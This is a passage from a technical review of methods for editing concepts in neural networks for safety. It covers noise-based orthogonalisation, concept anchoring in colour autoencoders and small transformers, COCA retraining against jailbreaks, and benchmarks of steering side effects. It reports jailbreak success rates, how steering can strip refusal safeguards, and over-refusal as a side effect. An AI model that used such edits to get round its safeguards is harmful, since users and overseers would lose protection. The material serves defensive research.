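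The earlier two-dimensional example shows how much each part contributes. Here the target is feature A, with direction (1, 0), and only feature B is active, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The simplified noise function gives a share of 0.6. Both readings are positive, so small noise passes through the ReLU unchanged. With equal importances, the noise adds 0.49σ² to the expected error. The table splits the resulting push on each vector into the part that turns it and the part that shortens it.

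| Source of the push | Turning, in units of σ² | Shortening, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| On B, through the noise function | 1.31 | 0 |
| On B, through the readout | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| On A, through the readout | 0 | 0.72 |

The noise mostly rotates B away from the target, as the developers intended. But it shortens A, the feature SONI is supposed to preserve, without rotating it. The ordinary reconstruction error resists this shortening, because a shorter vector gives readings that are too low. The balance between these two effects should shift as the noise grows, which fits the developers' finding that the target's vector shortened steadily as σ increased.

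Even the part that passes through the noise function does not strictly preserve length. Training moves in finite steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to a vector makes the vector slightly longer. A step one tenth as long as the vector lengthens it by 0.5 per cent. *AdamP* (2020) describes the resulting steady growth for any weights whose overall scale does not affect the loss.

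The proof also assumes that only one feature is active. The middle term is at right angles to the activation, which points along a feature's vector only when no other feature contributes to it. The five-feature result rules out pure rotation of the whole network, because two vectors shrank almost to zero and rotation preserves length.

### Why SONI fails when features occur together

SONI stopped working when inputs contained more than about one active feature on average. The target feature's vector collapsed and overlapped more with other features. The developers attribute this to co-activation, which does so much harm because of how their noise function works.

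The function responds to the whole activation rather than to individual features. Suppose the target and another feature are already at right angles, as SONI intends, and both are active at strength 1. The activation is then (1, 1), and its cosine with the target is 1/√2, or about 0.71. SONI therefore adds 71 per cent of the maximum noise even though there is nothing to correct. If the other feature is at half strength, the cosine rises to 0.89 and SONI adds even more noise.

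The network can reduce this penalty by weakening the target. If the target's vector has length L and the other vector has length 1, the noise adds σ²L⁴/(L² + 1) to the expected error. That is 0.5σ² when L is 1 and 0.36σ² when L is 0.9, so shortening the target by a tenth removes more than a quarter of the penalty. Two thirds of the gradient that shortens the target comes from the readout, and the rest comes through the noise function, the part that was supposed only to rotate vectors.

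Tilting the target away from the noise axis also reduces the penalty. If the target tilts by an angle φ into a dimension that neither feature was using, the penalty becomes 0.5σ² cos⁴φ. This is largest at φ = 0, so any small accidental tilt reduces the penalty, and the noise then pushes the target to tilt further. Collapse and movement of the target are the two failures the developers associate with co-activation.

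Co-activation can also hide overlap that SONI ought to correct. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and two other features have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosines with the target are 0.6 and −0.6. When the two features are equally active, their components along the target cancel, and SONI adds no noise to the activation. At full strength, for example, they add up to (0, 1.6).

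How often the target has company depends on the sparsity. Suppose each of n features is active independently with probability k/n, so that k features are active on average. When the target is active, the probability that all n − 1 others are absent is (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability of co-activation is therefore

1 − (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which approaches 1 − exp(−k) as n grows.

| Expected active features, k | 20 features | 1,600 features | Limit, 1 − exp(−k) |
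|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.2% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

A larger network does not solve the problem if the number of active features per input stays the same. At k = 3, the target occurs alone and free of noise on only one in twenty of the inputs that contain it. But the formula does not change suddenly at k = 1, so the point of failure probably also depends on how strong the noise is and on the relative strength and importance of the features.

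Very small networks did not show this failure. The developers explain that by the time features are common enough to cause it in such a network, the network no longer uses superposition, so little overlap remains to be removed.

One fix would be to switch off the noise whenever the target is present. Training would then be less likely to weaken the target, and the noise function would no longer need to be zero at a cosine of 1. But this requires a label or a reliable detector for every training input, and it would not reveal overlaps that cancel each other out.

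### Prospects in language models

The developers report no test of SONI on a language model. They also did not test whether the new geometry improves concept erasure, steering or any other safety task. No published follow-up appears to have done either. The developers suggest starting with a small transformer and a target direction found with a probe.

Co-activation is the most serious obstacle. A sentence can involve grammar, places, people and a topic at once. The developers leave open whether this is the kind of co-activation that defeats their method, but a rough calculation is discouraging. Miller and colleagues described Gemma 2 2B's activations with 20 active features per token, though they chose that number when setting up their autoencoder, so it does not measure how many features the model uses. If 20 independent features were active on average, the target would occur alone in only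 about two of every billion appearances.

When many features are active, the noise also penalises the target's presence much more than the overlap SONI is meant to remove. Suppose 20 orthogonal features of equal strength are active. If the target is one of them, the activation's cosine with the target is 0.22. If the target is absent but one of the 20 has a cosine of 0.1 with it, the activation's cosine with the target is 0.022. Because the penalty grows with the square of the noise, it is a hundred times as large in the first case.

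Real features are not independent either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained the same kind of autoencoder to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The network learned overlapping representations for words that often occur together, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". A target feature in such a network would often be active at the same time as the features that overlap it most.

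The useful overlap can account for most of a feature's reading. The output for feature i, before the ReLU, is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

In the ideal linear case, where the patterns of co-occurrence fit exactly into m dimensions, the squared lengths of all the feature vectors add up to m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1. An average word would supply a tenth of its own reading, and the words that occur with it would supply the rest. Moving those words' vectors to right angles with its own would remove nine tenths of the reading unless its own vector became much longer.

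This is an extreme case, because real text fits only approximately into fewer dimensions. But language models are commonly trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours useful overlap. They therefore probably contain some, and SONI cannot distinguish it from overlap caused by crowding when it adds noise.

A language model could also respond to the noise without changing any feature's direction. In the toy autoencoder, the same matrix writes and reads the features, so changing how the network reads a feature also changes its direction. A transformer writes and reads features with separate weights, so its later layers could learn to ignore the component of the activation along v. Camuto and colleagues found that noise penalises sensitivity, and ignoring this component would lower it. The loss would recover, but the overlap would remain and the model would use the target feature less.

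A more direct approach is to penalise the overlaps. For a single target, this means adding λ Σ (Wᵢ · v)² to the training loss, where the sum covers every feature except the target and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty depends only on the directions, so co-activation does not distort it, and it leaves the target's own length alone. It can still shorten the other vectors instead of turning them, unless training holds their lengths fixed. In the toy network, where all the directions are known, this would be a natural baseline for SONI, but the developers did not report this comparison. They wanted to avoid changing the loss because they considered structural penalties generally impractical for language models.

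Miller and colleagues have since shown that a similar penalty is practical on a model with two billion parameters, although theirs covered all pairs of features, not just those involving one target. To reduce computation, they calculated the penalty at each step for 1,024 features chosen at random from the 65,536 in their sparse autoencoder. That sample contains roughly 524,000 pairs, whereas a penalty for one target would need only 65,535 inner products per step.

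Their analysis also gives a reason to want less overlap when many features are active together. It assumes a simplified model with K active features, each of variance s², and an edit that changes one feature by δ. The upper limit on the average error in the model's output after the edit is proportional to

μ (Ks² + δ²)

where μ is the average squared overlap between features. With K = 20 and both s and δ equal to 1, 20 of the 21 units in the bracket come from interference among features that were already active, and only one comes from the edit. Inputs with many active features therefore stand to gain most from reduced overlap, and they are also the inputs on which SONI's noise works worst.

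## Reserving a place for a concept during training

Sparse Concept Anchoring sets the target direction before training begins and adds loss terms that draw the concept towards it, whereas SONI's noise acts on a network whose features already overlap. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the method on small networks that reproduce colours. They started early because networks become harder to reshape once early training has set their structure, and because few of the features in a large model concern safety, so reserving places for those few should leave the others free.

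Concept Concentration (COCA) has a similar aim but works on existing language models. It retrains a model to name the unsafe concept in a request before answering, in the hope that harmfulness will then lie along a direction that a linear edit can remove.

### The loss terms

The colour network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour into an activation with four or five entries, and its decoder rebuilds the colour. In between, the network divides the activation by its length, so every activation h lies on a sphere of radius 1. The direction reserved for red, v, is the first axis. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of some or all of these terms:

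| Term | Formula | Samples it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (hᵢ · hⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | all |
| Attraction to the red direction | 1 − h · v | labelled "red" |
| Attraction to the plane of the first two axes | sum of squares of the other entries | labelled "vibrant" |
| Repulsion from the red dimension | h₁² | all |
| Repulsion from the opposite direction | max(0, −h · v) | all |

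The separation term spreads out near-duplicate activations but does not make features orthogonal. It raises each pair's cosine to the power of 100, so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.00003.

The attraction term is smallest when h equals v. Since h has length 1, its other entries must then be zero. This is harmless for pure red, which has no other properties to represent. But a deceptive sentence also has a topic, a language and a grammatical structure, and a strong pull towards a "deception" direction would push the entries that represent these towards zero.

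Repulsion from the red dimension acts on red samples too, so it works against the attraction. Pure red receives its label only 8 per cent of the time, as explained below. If λ_a and λ_r are the weights of the attraction and the repulsion, and c is the cosine between pure red's activation and v, the average contribution of the two terms is

0.08 λ_a (1 − c) + λ_r c²

which is smallest at c = 0.04 λ_a/λ_r. For these terms alone to bring red all the way to its axis, the attraction needs at least 25 times the weight of the repulsion. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore change the weights during training. Strong repulsion first clears the dimension, and attraction later moves red into it. They found no set of constant weights that worked well.

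### Labels and training runs

To imitate careless labelling, each colour receives the label "red" at random, with probability

0.08 [r (1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1. This gives 8 per cent for pure red, 0.8 per cent for orange and 0.03 per cent for yellow. A training run had about 83 red labels among 96,064 samples, or 0.09 per cent.

The labels are less scarce than that proportion suggests, because the samples come from a grid of only 512 colours. Each colour appears about 188 times, and pure red alone would receive about 15 labels. Documents in a language model's training data repeat much less often, so the same proportion of labels might not be enough there.

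Fraser and Wielopolski compared two designs, training 60 networks with different random starting points for each experiment. The "anchored" design has four latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 16 units on each side. It uses only attraction, and about 108 labels for vibrant colours arrange the hues as a colour wheel. The "isolated" design has five latent dimensions and two hidden layers of 10 units on each side, and it adds both kinds of repulsion.

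Colour has only three degrees of freedom. Because every activation has length 1, four latent dimensions provide three degrees of freedom and five provide four. Both designs have enough to represent colour, so the experiments do not test the method under superposition.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

The team removed red in two ways. Suppression is an orthogonal projection that subtracts the activation's component along v while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. Because ablation comes before the normalisation step, the network rescales the remaining activation to length 1. The table shows how much the mean squared error for each colour increased from a starting error of 0.00.

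| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When training used only the attraction term, zeroing the red dimension damaged cyan as much as red. The term determines where red goes but leaves the negative half of the axis free. Cyan is opposite red on the hue circle, so a network that places red at +1 can place cyan at −1. *Experiment 2.8*, one of the project's notebooks, describes the axis as encoding warmth, with warm colours at one end and cool ones at the other. The colour-wheel labels encourage this layout but are not its only cause, since ablation still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a network with no "vibrant" labels.

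Suppression, which is reversible, left cyan intact because it can act on only one end of the axis. The paper's main formula is an ordinary projection, which would also remove negative values along the axis, but the general version in its appendix sets the strength of the edit to zero when the value is negative. Zeroing weights affects both ends, so a permanent deletion needs a dimension that nothing else uses.

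The repulsion terms clear the negative half of the axis, but the isolated design also has an extra dimension and extra layers, so the table does not show the effect of repulsion alone. The team had first tried repelling colours from the direction opposite red without enlarging the network. According to *Experiment 2.9*, the colours moved away from that direction, but ablation then removed far more than red. According to the notebook, this happened because the smaller network could not satisfy all the constraints at once, so the team enlarged it.

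Fraser and Wielopolski describe the errors for red as close to "theoretical bounds" of 0.25 for suppression and 0.333 for ablation. Rebuilding red as middle grey gives an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random colour gives 0.333 on average. These are expected values rather than bounds, and the results slightly exceed both. Rebuilding red as black would also give 0.333, so that error alone is not enough evidence that the output is random.

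The colours in the table also favour the method, because none is close to red. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the team's less technical account, reports that suppression degraded orange somewhat. This was intended, since the error should rise with a colour's similarity to red. Suppressing a safety concept in this way would therefore also remove part of the representation of related but legitimate content.

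Some concepts need more than one dimension. In another test, the team confined vibrant colours to a plane and then ablated it. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but changed by 0.00 for black, grey and white.

### Variation between runs

The table describes the best of 60 networks for each design. The team measured selectivity by R², the proportion of the variation in error across colours that is explained by the square (for suppression) or cube (for ablation) of their similarity to red. From the networks with the best trade-offs between selectivity, reconstruction and organisation of the latent space, they chose the one with the highest R².

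| Experiment | All 60 runs | Selected network |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Weight ablation, isolated design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression worked about equally well in every run, but the results of ablation varied. Someone who trained one isolated network could easily get a much less selective deletion than the table of errors suggests. Training 60 copies and keeping the best is easy with a tiny autoencoder but infeasible with a large language model.

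Much of the variation probably comes from the normalisation after ablation. Suppose red's activation before normalisation is (2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). Zeroing the first entry leaves (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), which normalisation scales up to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The output then depends entirely on a small residue that differs from run to run. Fraser later reported that having the deletion send red inputs to a fixed, chosen place solved the problem.

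### From colours to transformers

Fraser has since moved to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Progress updates on the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, describe six experiments, each with hypotheses fixed in advance. The networks have four layers and activations with 64 entries, and they learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" with a vocabulary of 216 colours. According to *SCA2*, the project's code repository, the task is artificial because if the method failed in a natural-language model, it would be hard to tell whether the method or some other part of the training was at fault.

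Each label applies to a whole equation and does not show which word is red, much as a label on a paragraph might show that it contains a lie but not where. In the first experiment, training pulled every position in a labelled equation equally towards the reserved direction. Red ended up along that direction, but the other colours drifted towards it too. Restoring the repulsion term limited the drift.

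Fraser then replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the positions already closest to the target. Suppose the attraction loss is 0.2 at the red word and 1 at each of the other four positions. An average gives each position a fifth of the pull, while a soft minimum that weights each position by exp(−loss/0.2) gives the red word 93 per cent. In the experiments, the pull was concentrated on the red word whether it came first or second in the equation.

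The model's accuracy at mixing colours was essentially unchanged. In the final tests, constant attraction and half the training were enough, but the repulsion still had to change over time. When Fraser applied the same total repulsion at a constant strength, a colour's similarity to red no longer determined how closely it aligned with the reserved direction.

These results show that the method can place a concept in a small transformer, but the published updates do not report any test of deleting it. The next stage of the project will cover suppression and deletion, as well as anchoring an operation such as addition. A later stage will test whether a model can lose the ability to complete an equation but still judge whether one is correct. The project will then move to natural-language models, with sycophancy as the leading candidate for a safety target.

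Deletion could be harder in a transformer than in the autoencoder, where all information passes through one small activation. A transformer's later layers can retrieve information from other words through attention, or from earlier layers through the residual stream. The attraction term rewards a copy of the concept in the reserved place but does not penalise a second copy elsewhere. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists this kind of bypass as an open question.

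The same article responds to the objection that training on a model's activations might teach it to hide what it represents. It argues that the loss never penalises the model for representing red, and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. This is reasonable as long as nobody deletes the concept and then continues training. If the task still requires the concept, further training would reward the model for relearning it elsewhere.

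### How COCA retrains a language model

Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced COCA in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), after finding that edits to a model's activations often failed against jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. A later version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

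COCA changes the training answers. For each unsafe request, GPT-4o expands a standard refusal into a fixed sequence: reason about the request, list its concepts, check which are unsafe, decide whether to refuse, and respond. For a question about evading the police, the list might contain "evading law enforcement" and "illegal activities". Yang and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 unsafe requests and 60,000 helpful ones, which took about 24 hours on one GPU.

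Most of the training used one of two lightweight methods that leave the original weights alone. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. ReFT replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R, W and b are learned. Both methods adjust activations so that the model produces the desired answers. Neither looks for a harmfulness direction and deletes it.

### The infeasibility result

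Yang and colleagues justify the retraining with a theorem about nonlinear erasure. Let x be an activation with average μ, and let z be a harmfulness label that is statistically dependent on x. Let r be any function for which r(x) is independent of z, so that no classifier of any kind can recover the label. The theorem states that unless r is constant,

E‖r(x) − x‖² > E‖x − μ‖²

Replacing every activation with the average would change them less than any other method of complete erasure. The team concludes that perfect erasure must destroy all useful information.

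The theorem is false as stated. Suppose x = (z, u), where z and u are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The function r(x) = (0, u) is independent of z and leaves u unchanged. Its mean squared change is 1, whereas replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), gives 2.

The proof's error is in the cross term, E[(r(x) − μ) · (x − μ)]. The proof replaces x with its average for each value of z, which makes the term zero. That step would require r(x) and x to be unrelated once z is known, but r(x) is computed from x. In the example, the cross term equals 1.

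Even where the inequality holds, the conclusion does not follow, because a large change to the activations can leave useful information intact. In the earlier example, one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2. The absolute value of x has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the class, but it preserves the size of every value. Replacing x with its absolute value gives a mean squared change of 4, compared with 2 for the constant. However, the later layers of a fixed model might not be able to use the information that remains.

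Like linear erasure, nonlinear erasure does some damage to any task correlated with the erased label. It is also hard in practice, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. However, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees. The method learns a representation independent of the concept, which a decoder can then combine with any chosen value of the concept.

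### Does naming the concept concentrate it?

A second result is meant to show that COCA gathers harmfulness into one direction. It assumes a model with two outputs trained together, one predicting whether the request is harmful and the other whether to refuse. If w is the weight vector of the harmfulness output, h̃ the transformed activation and γ the strength of a penalty on large weights, then at any point where training settles,

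Cov(h̃, z) = (α + γ) w

for some constant α. The derivation approximates the output's S-shaped curve by a straight line and assumes that h̃ varies about equally in all directions. It also leaves out the effect of w on the refusal output, which receives the harmfulness prediction as an input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, since they fine-tune an ordinary language model that has no separate outputs of this kind.

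The equation does not prove that COCA concentrates harmfulness. In any model, a yes-or-no label has a single covariance vector, and deleting it achieves linear guardedness whether or not the model was trained with COCA. To support COCA, evidence must show that little nonlinear information about harmfulness remains after the deletion, which covariance does not measure.

The empirical evidence for concentration is a plot of the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 16. After COCA training, harmful and helpful prompts form clearly separate groups, and jailbreaks lie closer to plain harmful requests. This is encouraging, but a property that can be decoded from the activations is not necessarily safe to remove.

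### Results against jailbreaks

Yang and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average success rate, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Method | Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| LoFiT | COCA | 10% | 17% |
| LoFiT | SRG, another reasoning format | 17% | 19% |
| ReFT | Ordinary | 44% | 40% |
| ReFT | COCA | 22% | 21% |
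| Representation rerouting | Without COCA | 8% | 7% |
| Representation rerouting | COCA | 7% | 6% |
| Affine concept editing | None | 9% | 9% |

COCA's answers made both trained edits much more robust. With LoFiT, they also lowered the success rate of a separate set of adversarial prompts in all four models tested, for example from 52.4 to 20.1 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 28.5 to 8.0 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Attacks that hide a request in computer code still succeeded 36 per cent of the time on Llama and 62 per cent on Gemma.

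COCA achieved this gain without making the models refuse everything. Llama's average score on five mathematics and coding tests was 43.6 with ordinary answers and 44.3 with COCA's. Qwen refused 21.2 per cent of safe questions, down from 32.8 per cent. The two methods at the bottom of the table resisted attacks as well or better, but they had serious drawbacks. Affine concept editing, which adjusts activations along a refusal direction without any training, cut Llama's score on GSM8K to 7.3 per cent, against 54.7 per cent for ordinary LoFiT. Representation rerouting, which sends harmful activations in unrelated directions, produced garbled or repetitive text for 36 per cent of prompts from one type of attack and for every prompt from another.

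COCA's results on Qwen differ by only about two points from those of SRG, which also trains a model to reason about safety. This suggests that much of COCA's benefit comes from reasoning before answering. COCA's emphasis on specific concepts also seems to help, because attacks succeeded more often when the team replaced the named concepts with a generic one, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". Neither comparison measures whether the activations have become easier to edit.

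No experiment measures this directly. Affine concept editing is the closest method in the table to linear erasure, and the team applied it only without COCA. A direct test would fit the same eraser, such as LEACE, to one model before and after COCA training, then compare how well a nonlinear probe could still detect harmfulness and how much general ability the model lost in each case.

### Anchoring and concentration compared

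| | Sparse Concept Anchoring | COCA |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 83 noisy yes-or-no labels for one colour | Written reasoning for 10,000 unsafe requests, plus 60,000 helpful examples |
| Access to training | From the start, with extra loss terms on activations | Fine-tuning of an existing open model |
| Location of the concept | Chosen in advance | Has to be found afterwards |
| Largest models tested | Transformer with 64-entry activations | Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
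| Evidence of clean deletion | Colour autoencoders only | None |

COCA's labels require far more work, but a language model can write them. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the average jailbreak success rate rose only from about 10 to 13 per cent. Anchoring requires less information about each example but much more control over training, and only the developer of a large model has that control. Fraser also plans to try the method on an existing open model, where it would lose the advantage of starting before the network's structure is fixed.

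Developers who want fewer successful jailbreaks now have better evidence for COCA than for anchoring, and COCA's value does not depend on the theory behind it. Anchoring is closer to the goal of separating one direction and leaving the others alone, because it specifies the direction in advance and its repulsion terms act only on that direction. The next important test of anchoring is whether deleting red from the colour-mixing transformer stops the model from completing equations that involve red but leaves it able to complete all the others.

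## Checking side effects and whether the feature is gone

An edit that stops a model from showing the target behaviour can still fail in two ways. It may have changed other behaviours, or it may have suppressed the target behaviour without removing it, so that a small later change brings it back. Ordinary capability tests can miss both failures.

### Measuring what else changed

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of steering on 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives". Five were targets for steering: refusal of harmful requests, explicit bias, implicit bias, answers that contradict a supplied text, and answers with no factual support. The other four were social behaviours (such as sycophancy and posing as human), reasoning, epistemic integrity (such as rewording a user's opinion without altering it) and normative judgement (moral and political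 questions).

The team applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods, DIM and ACE, find the target direction from a difference in means and remove it. DIM does this throughout the model by orthogonal projection, while ACE works at one layer and sets the component along that direction to its average over the examples without the property. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a direction to the activations.

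If y is the score on a dataset before the edit and y′ the score afterwards, the benchmark's two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² ), over all the other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, so if the score y rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the maximum is 1, effectiveness is 0.5. For refusal, y is the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, so high effectiveness means the edit has removed the safeguard. Siu and colleagues did not test strengthening refusal, because that tends to make a model refuse everything.

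Suppose an edit changes the scores on four other datasets by 0.02, −0.01, 0.10 and 0. The squares of these changes average 0.002625, and the entanglement is the square root of that average, 0.051. Four changes of 0.051 would give the same result, although a developer might accept those and reject a change of 0.10. Adding twelve datasets with unchanged scores would lower the entanglement to 0.026, making the large change harder to detect.

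Squaring also hides whether a change was good or bad. If higher scores are better, nearly all the entanglement in this example comes from an improvement. Reversing every sign would turn that improvement into damage, but the measure would still be 0.051. Siu and colleagues therefore also split the measure into a harmful part and a beneficial part, whose squares add up to the square of the whole. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The beneficial changes were mostly small, and the harmful ones made up 84.3 per cent of the squared total.

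### Steady reasoning, unstable social behaviour

The table gives the average entanglement in percentage points. It leaves out political views, where neither direction of change counts as better.

| Behaviour measured | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
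| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing refusal barely changed reasoning, so testing only reasoning would suggest that it had almost no side effects. Social behaviours changed about fourteen times as much, and 99 per cent of the squared change in social behaviours was harmful. The worst single decline in a social behaviour was 76 per cent, and the worst in commonsense morality was 26 per cent. Most of the change in epistemic integrity, however, was an improvement.

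These averages probably understate the side effects of a successful edit, because the refusal column averages over all five methods, including three that barely affected their target. On the validation prompts, the models complied with 54 to 80 per cent of harmful requests under the two deletion methods, but never more than 7 per cent under the three additive methods.

The smallest entanglement figures may be partly noise. Squaring makes every random fluctuation positive, so even a harmless edit would show some entanglement. Each test of social behaviour had only about 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Its agreement with human judges on these tests averages 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A set of random directions would show how much entanglement to expect from any disturbance of the same size, but none of the five methods uses random directions.

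Side effects also differed between models. Reducing hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Removing refusal made Llama much more biased on some tests but had a negligible effect on Qwen. A developer therefore cannot rely on side-effect measurements from another model.

The team had already screened out any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. No setting of DIM on Gemma passed this screen when the target was refusal. Without the screen, entanglement often more than doubled when the target was refusal or hallucination. The team also tried applying the edit only to prompts whose activations resembled the target. For refusal, this kept the greater effectiveness of the unscreened edits and caused little more entanglement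 than the screened ones. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the edit was often applied when it should not have been.

Siu and colleagues also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. An edit that does very little can still score well on this ratio. LAT scored 8.37 for reducing bias in Qwen, close to ACE's 9.68 for removing refusal, although no method reached 20 per cent effectiveness on bias. It is safer to set a minimum effect on the target, then compare side effects among the edits that reach it.

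Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition could explain these side effects. Their experiments do not test this, because they measure behaviour without identifying which overlapping features caused each change. The experiments also stopped every answer after 64 tokens, so they would not show behaviour that emerges later in a long answer.

### Safety changes that capability tests miss

An edit made during training can have side effects even after it is removed. In preventative steering, developers add the direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, then remove it before the model is used. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, fine-tuning should change the weights less to produce it. Earlier work recommended the method partly because it preserved scores on the knowledge test MMLU.

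Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether this steering also preserved refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for hallucination. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and attack success is the share of them that the model fulfilled.

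| Model | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The edit affected refusal far more than hallucination, which was its intended target. Most of the change in refusal occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 per cent in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the answers remained coherent.

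Here the side effect was an improvement, but from a poor baseline. Without steering, Llama fulfilled 61 per cent of the harmful requests after training on the hallucination data and 8 per cent after training on the sycophancy data. Much of the gain may therefore come from preventing damage from the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues did not try a random vector of the same size, so it is unclear whether the hallucination direction matters or whether any sufficiently large disturbance would have had the same effect.

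For sycophancy, the two safety tests gave different results. As steering increased, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while Llama's compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. For Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate started and ended at 48 per cent, but compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The 17-point rise is less likely to be, and a developer who used only HarmBench would have missed it.

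Li and colleagues, cited earlier on the overlap between steering vectors and refusal, measured the same kind of side effect while steering models during use. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Steering towards an apparently unrelated trait raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points.

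A vector that pointed towards refusal made the model refuse many more harmless requests, and one that pointed away from it made the model refuse fewer. A lower attack success rate may therefore mean only that the model has become less willing to answer anything, so evaluations need to report it alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests.

Even a small cosine with the refusal direction could predict a large change in attack success. In Qwen 32B, the fitted line implies that a cosine of −0.1 adds about 19 percentage points to attack success for each unit of steering strength, under one of the two templates. The corresponding figure for Llama 7B is about 4 points. Deleting a direction barely affects another direction with so small a cosine to it, but steering adds a long vector, whose component along refusal can still be large compared with the model's normal variation. Li and colleagues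 did not rescale their vectors to a common length, so longer vectors may explain part of the difference between models.

Their capability tests show how an unchanged score can mislead. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, but steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by up to 8.5 points and raised Qwen 7B's by up to 12.3. Gemma scored 22.0 per cent in every condition, but guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give 25 per cent, so its score had little room to fall. On TriviaQA, each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, with every vector and strength, which makes it doubtful that the steering was active during that test. Before trusting a capability score, a tester should confirm that the unedited model does well on the test and that the edit changes at least some of its answers.

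### Silencing an output without removing the feature

A behaviour can disappear because the network no longer represents the feature, or because the last step no longer reports it. In a language model, it is hard to tell these apart. Samanta and colleagues studied the difference in the small autoencoders described earlier, where sixteen features share four dimensions and features A and B point in opposite directions. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, and the two can occur together. The network computes

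h = Ex and output = ReLU(Uh + b)

where the encoder E writes the features into the activation h, and the decoder U and the biases b read them back. To silence B, the team added a penalty on the square of B's output and continued training the decoder and biases, with the encoder frozen.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. If two inputs with B score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every score by 100 would not change the AUROC, because only the order matters. If every score is zero, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

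| Edit | AUROC for B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
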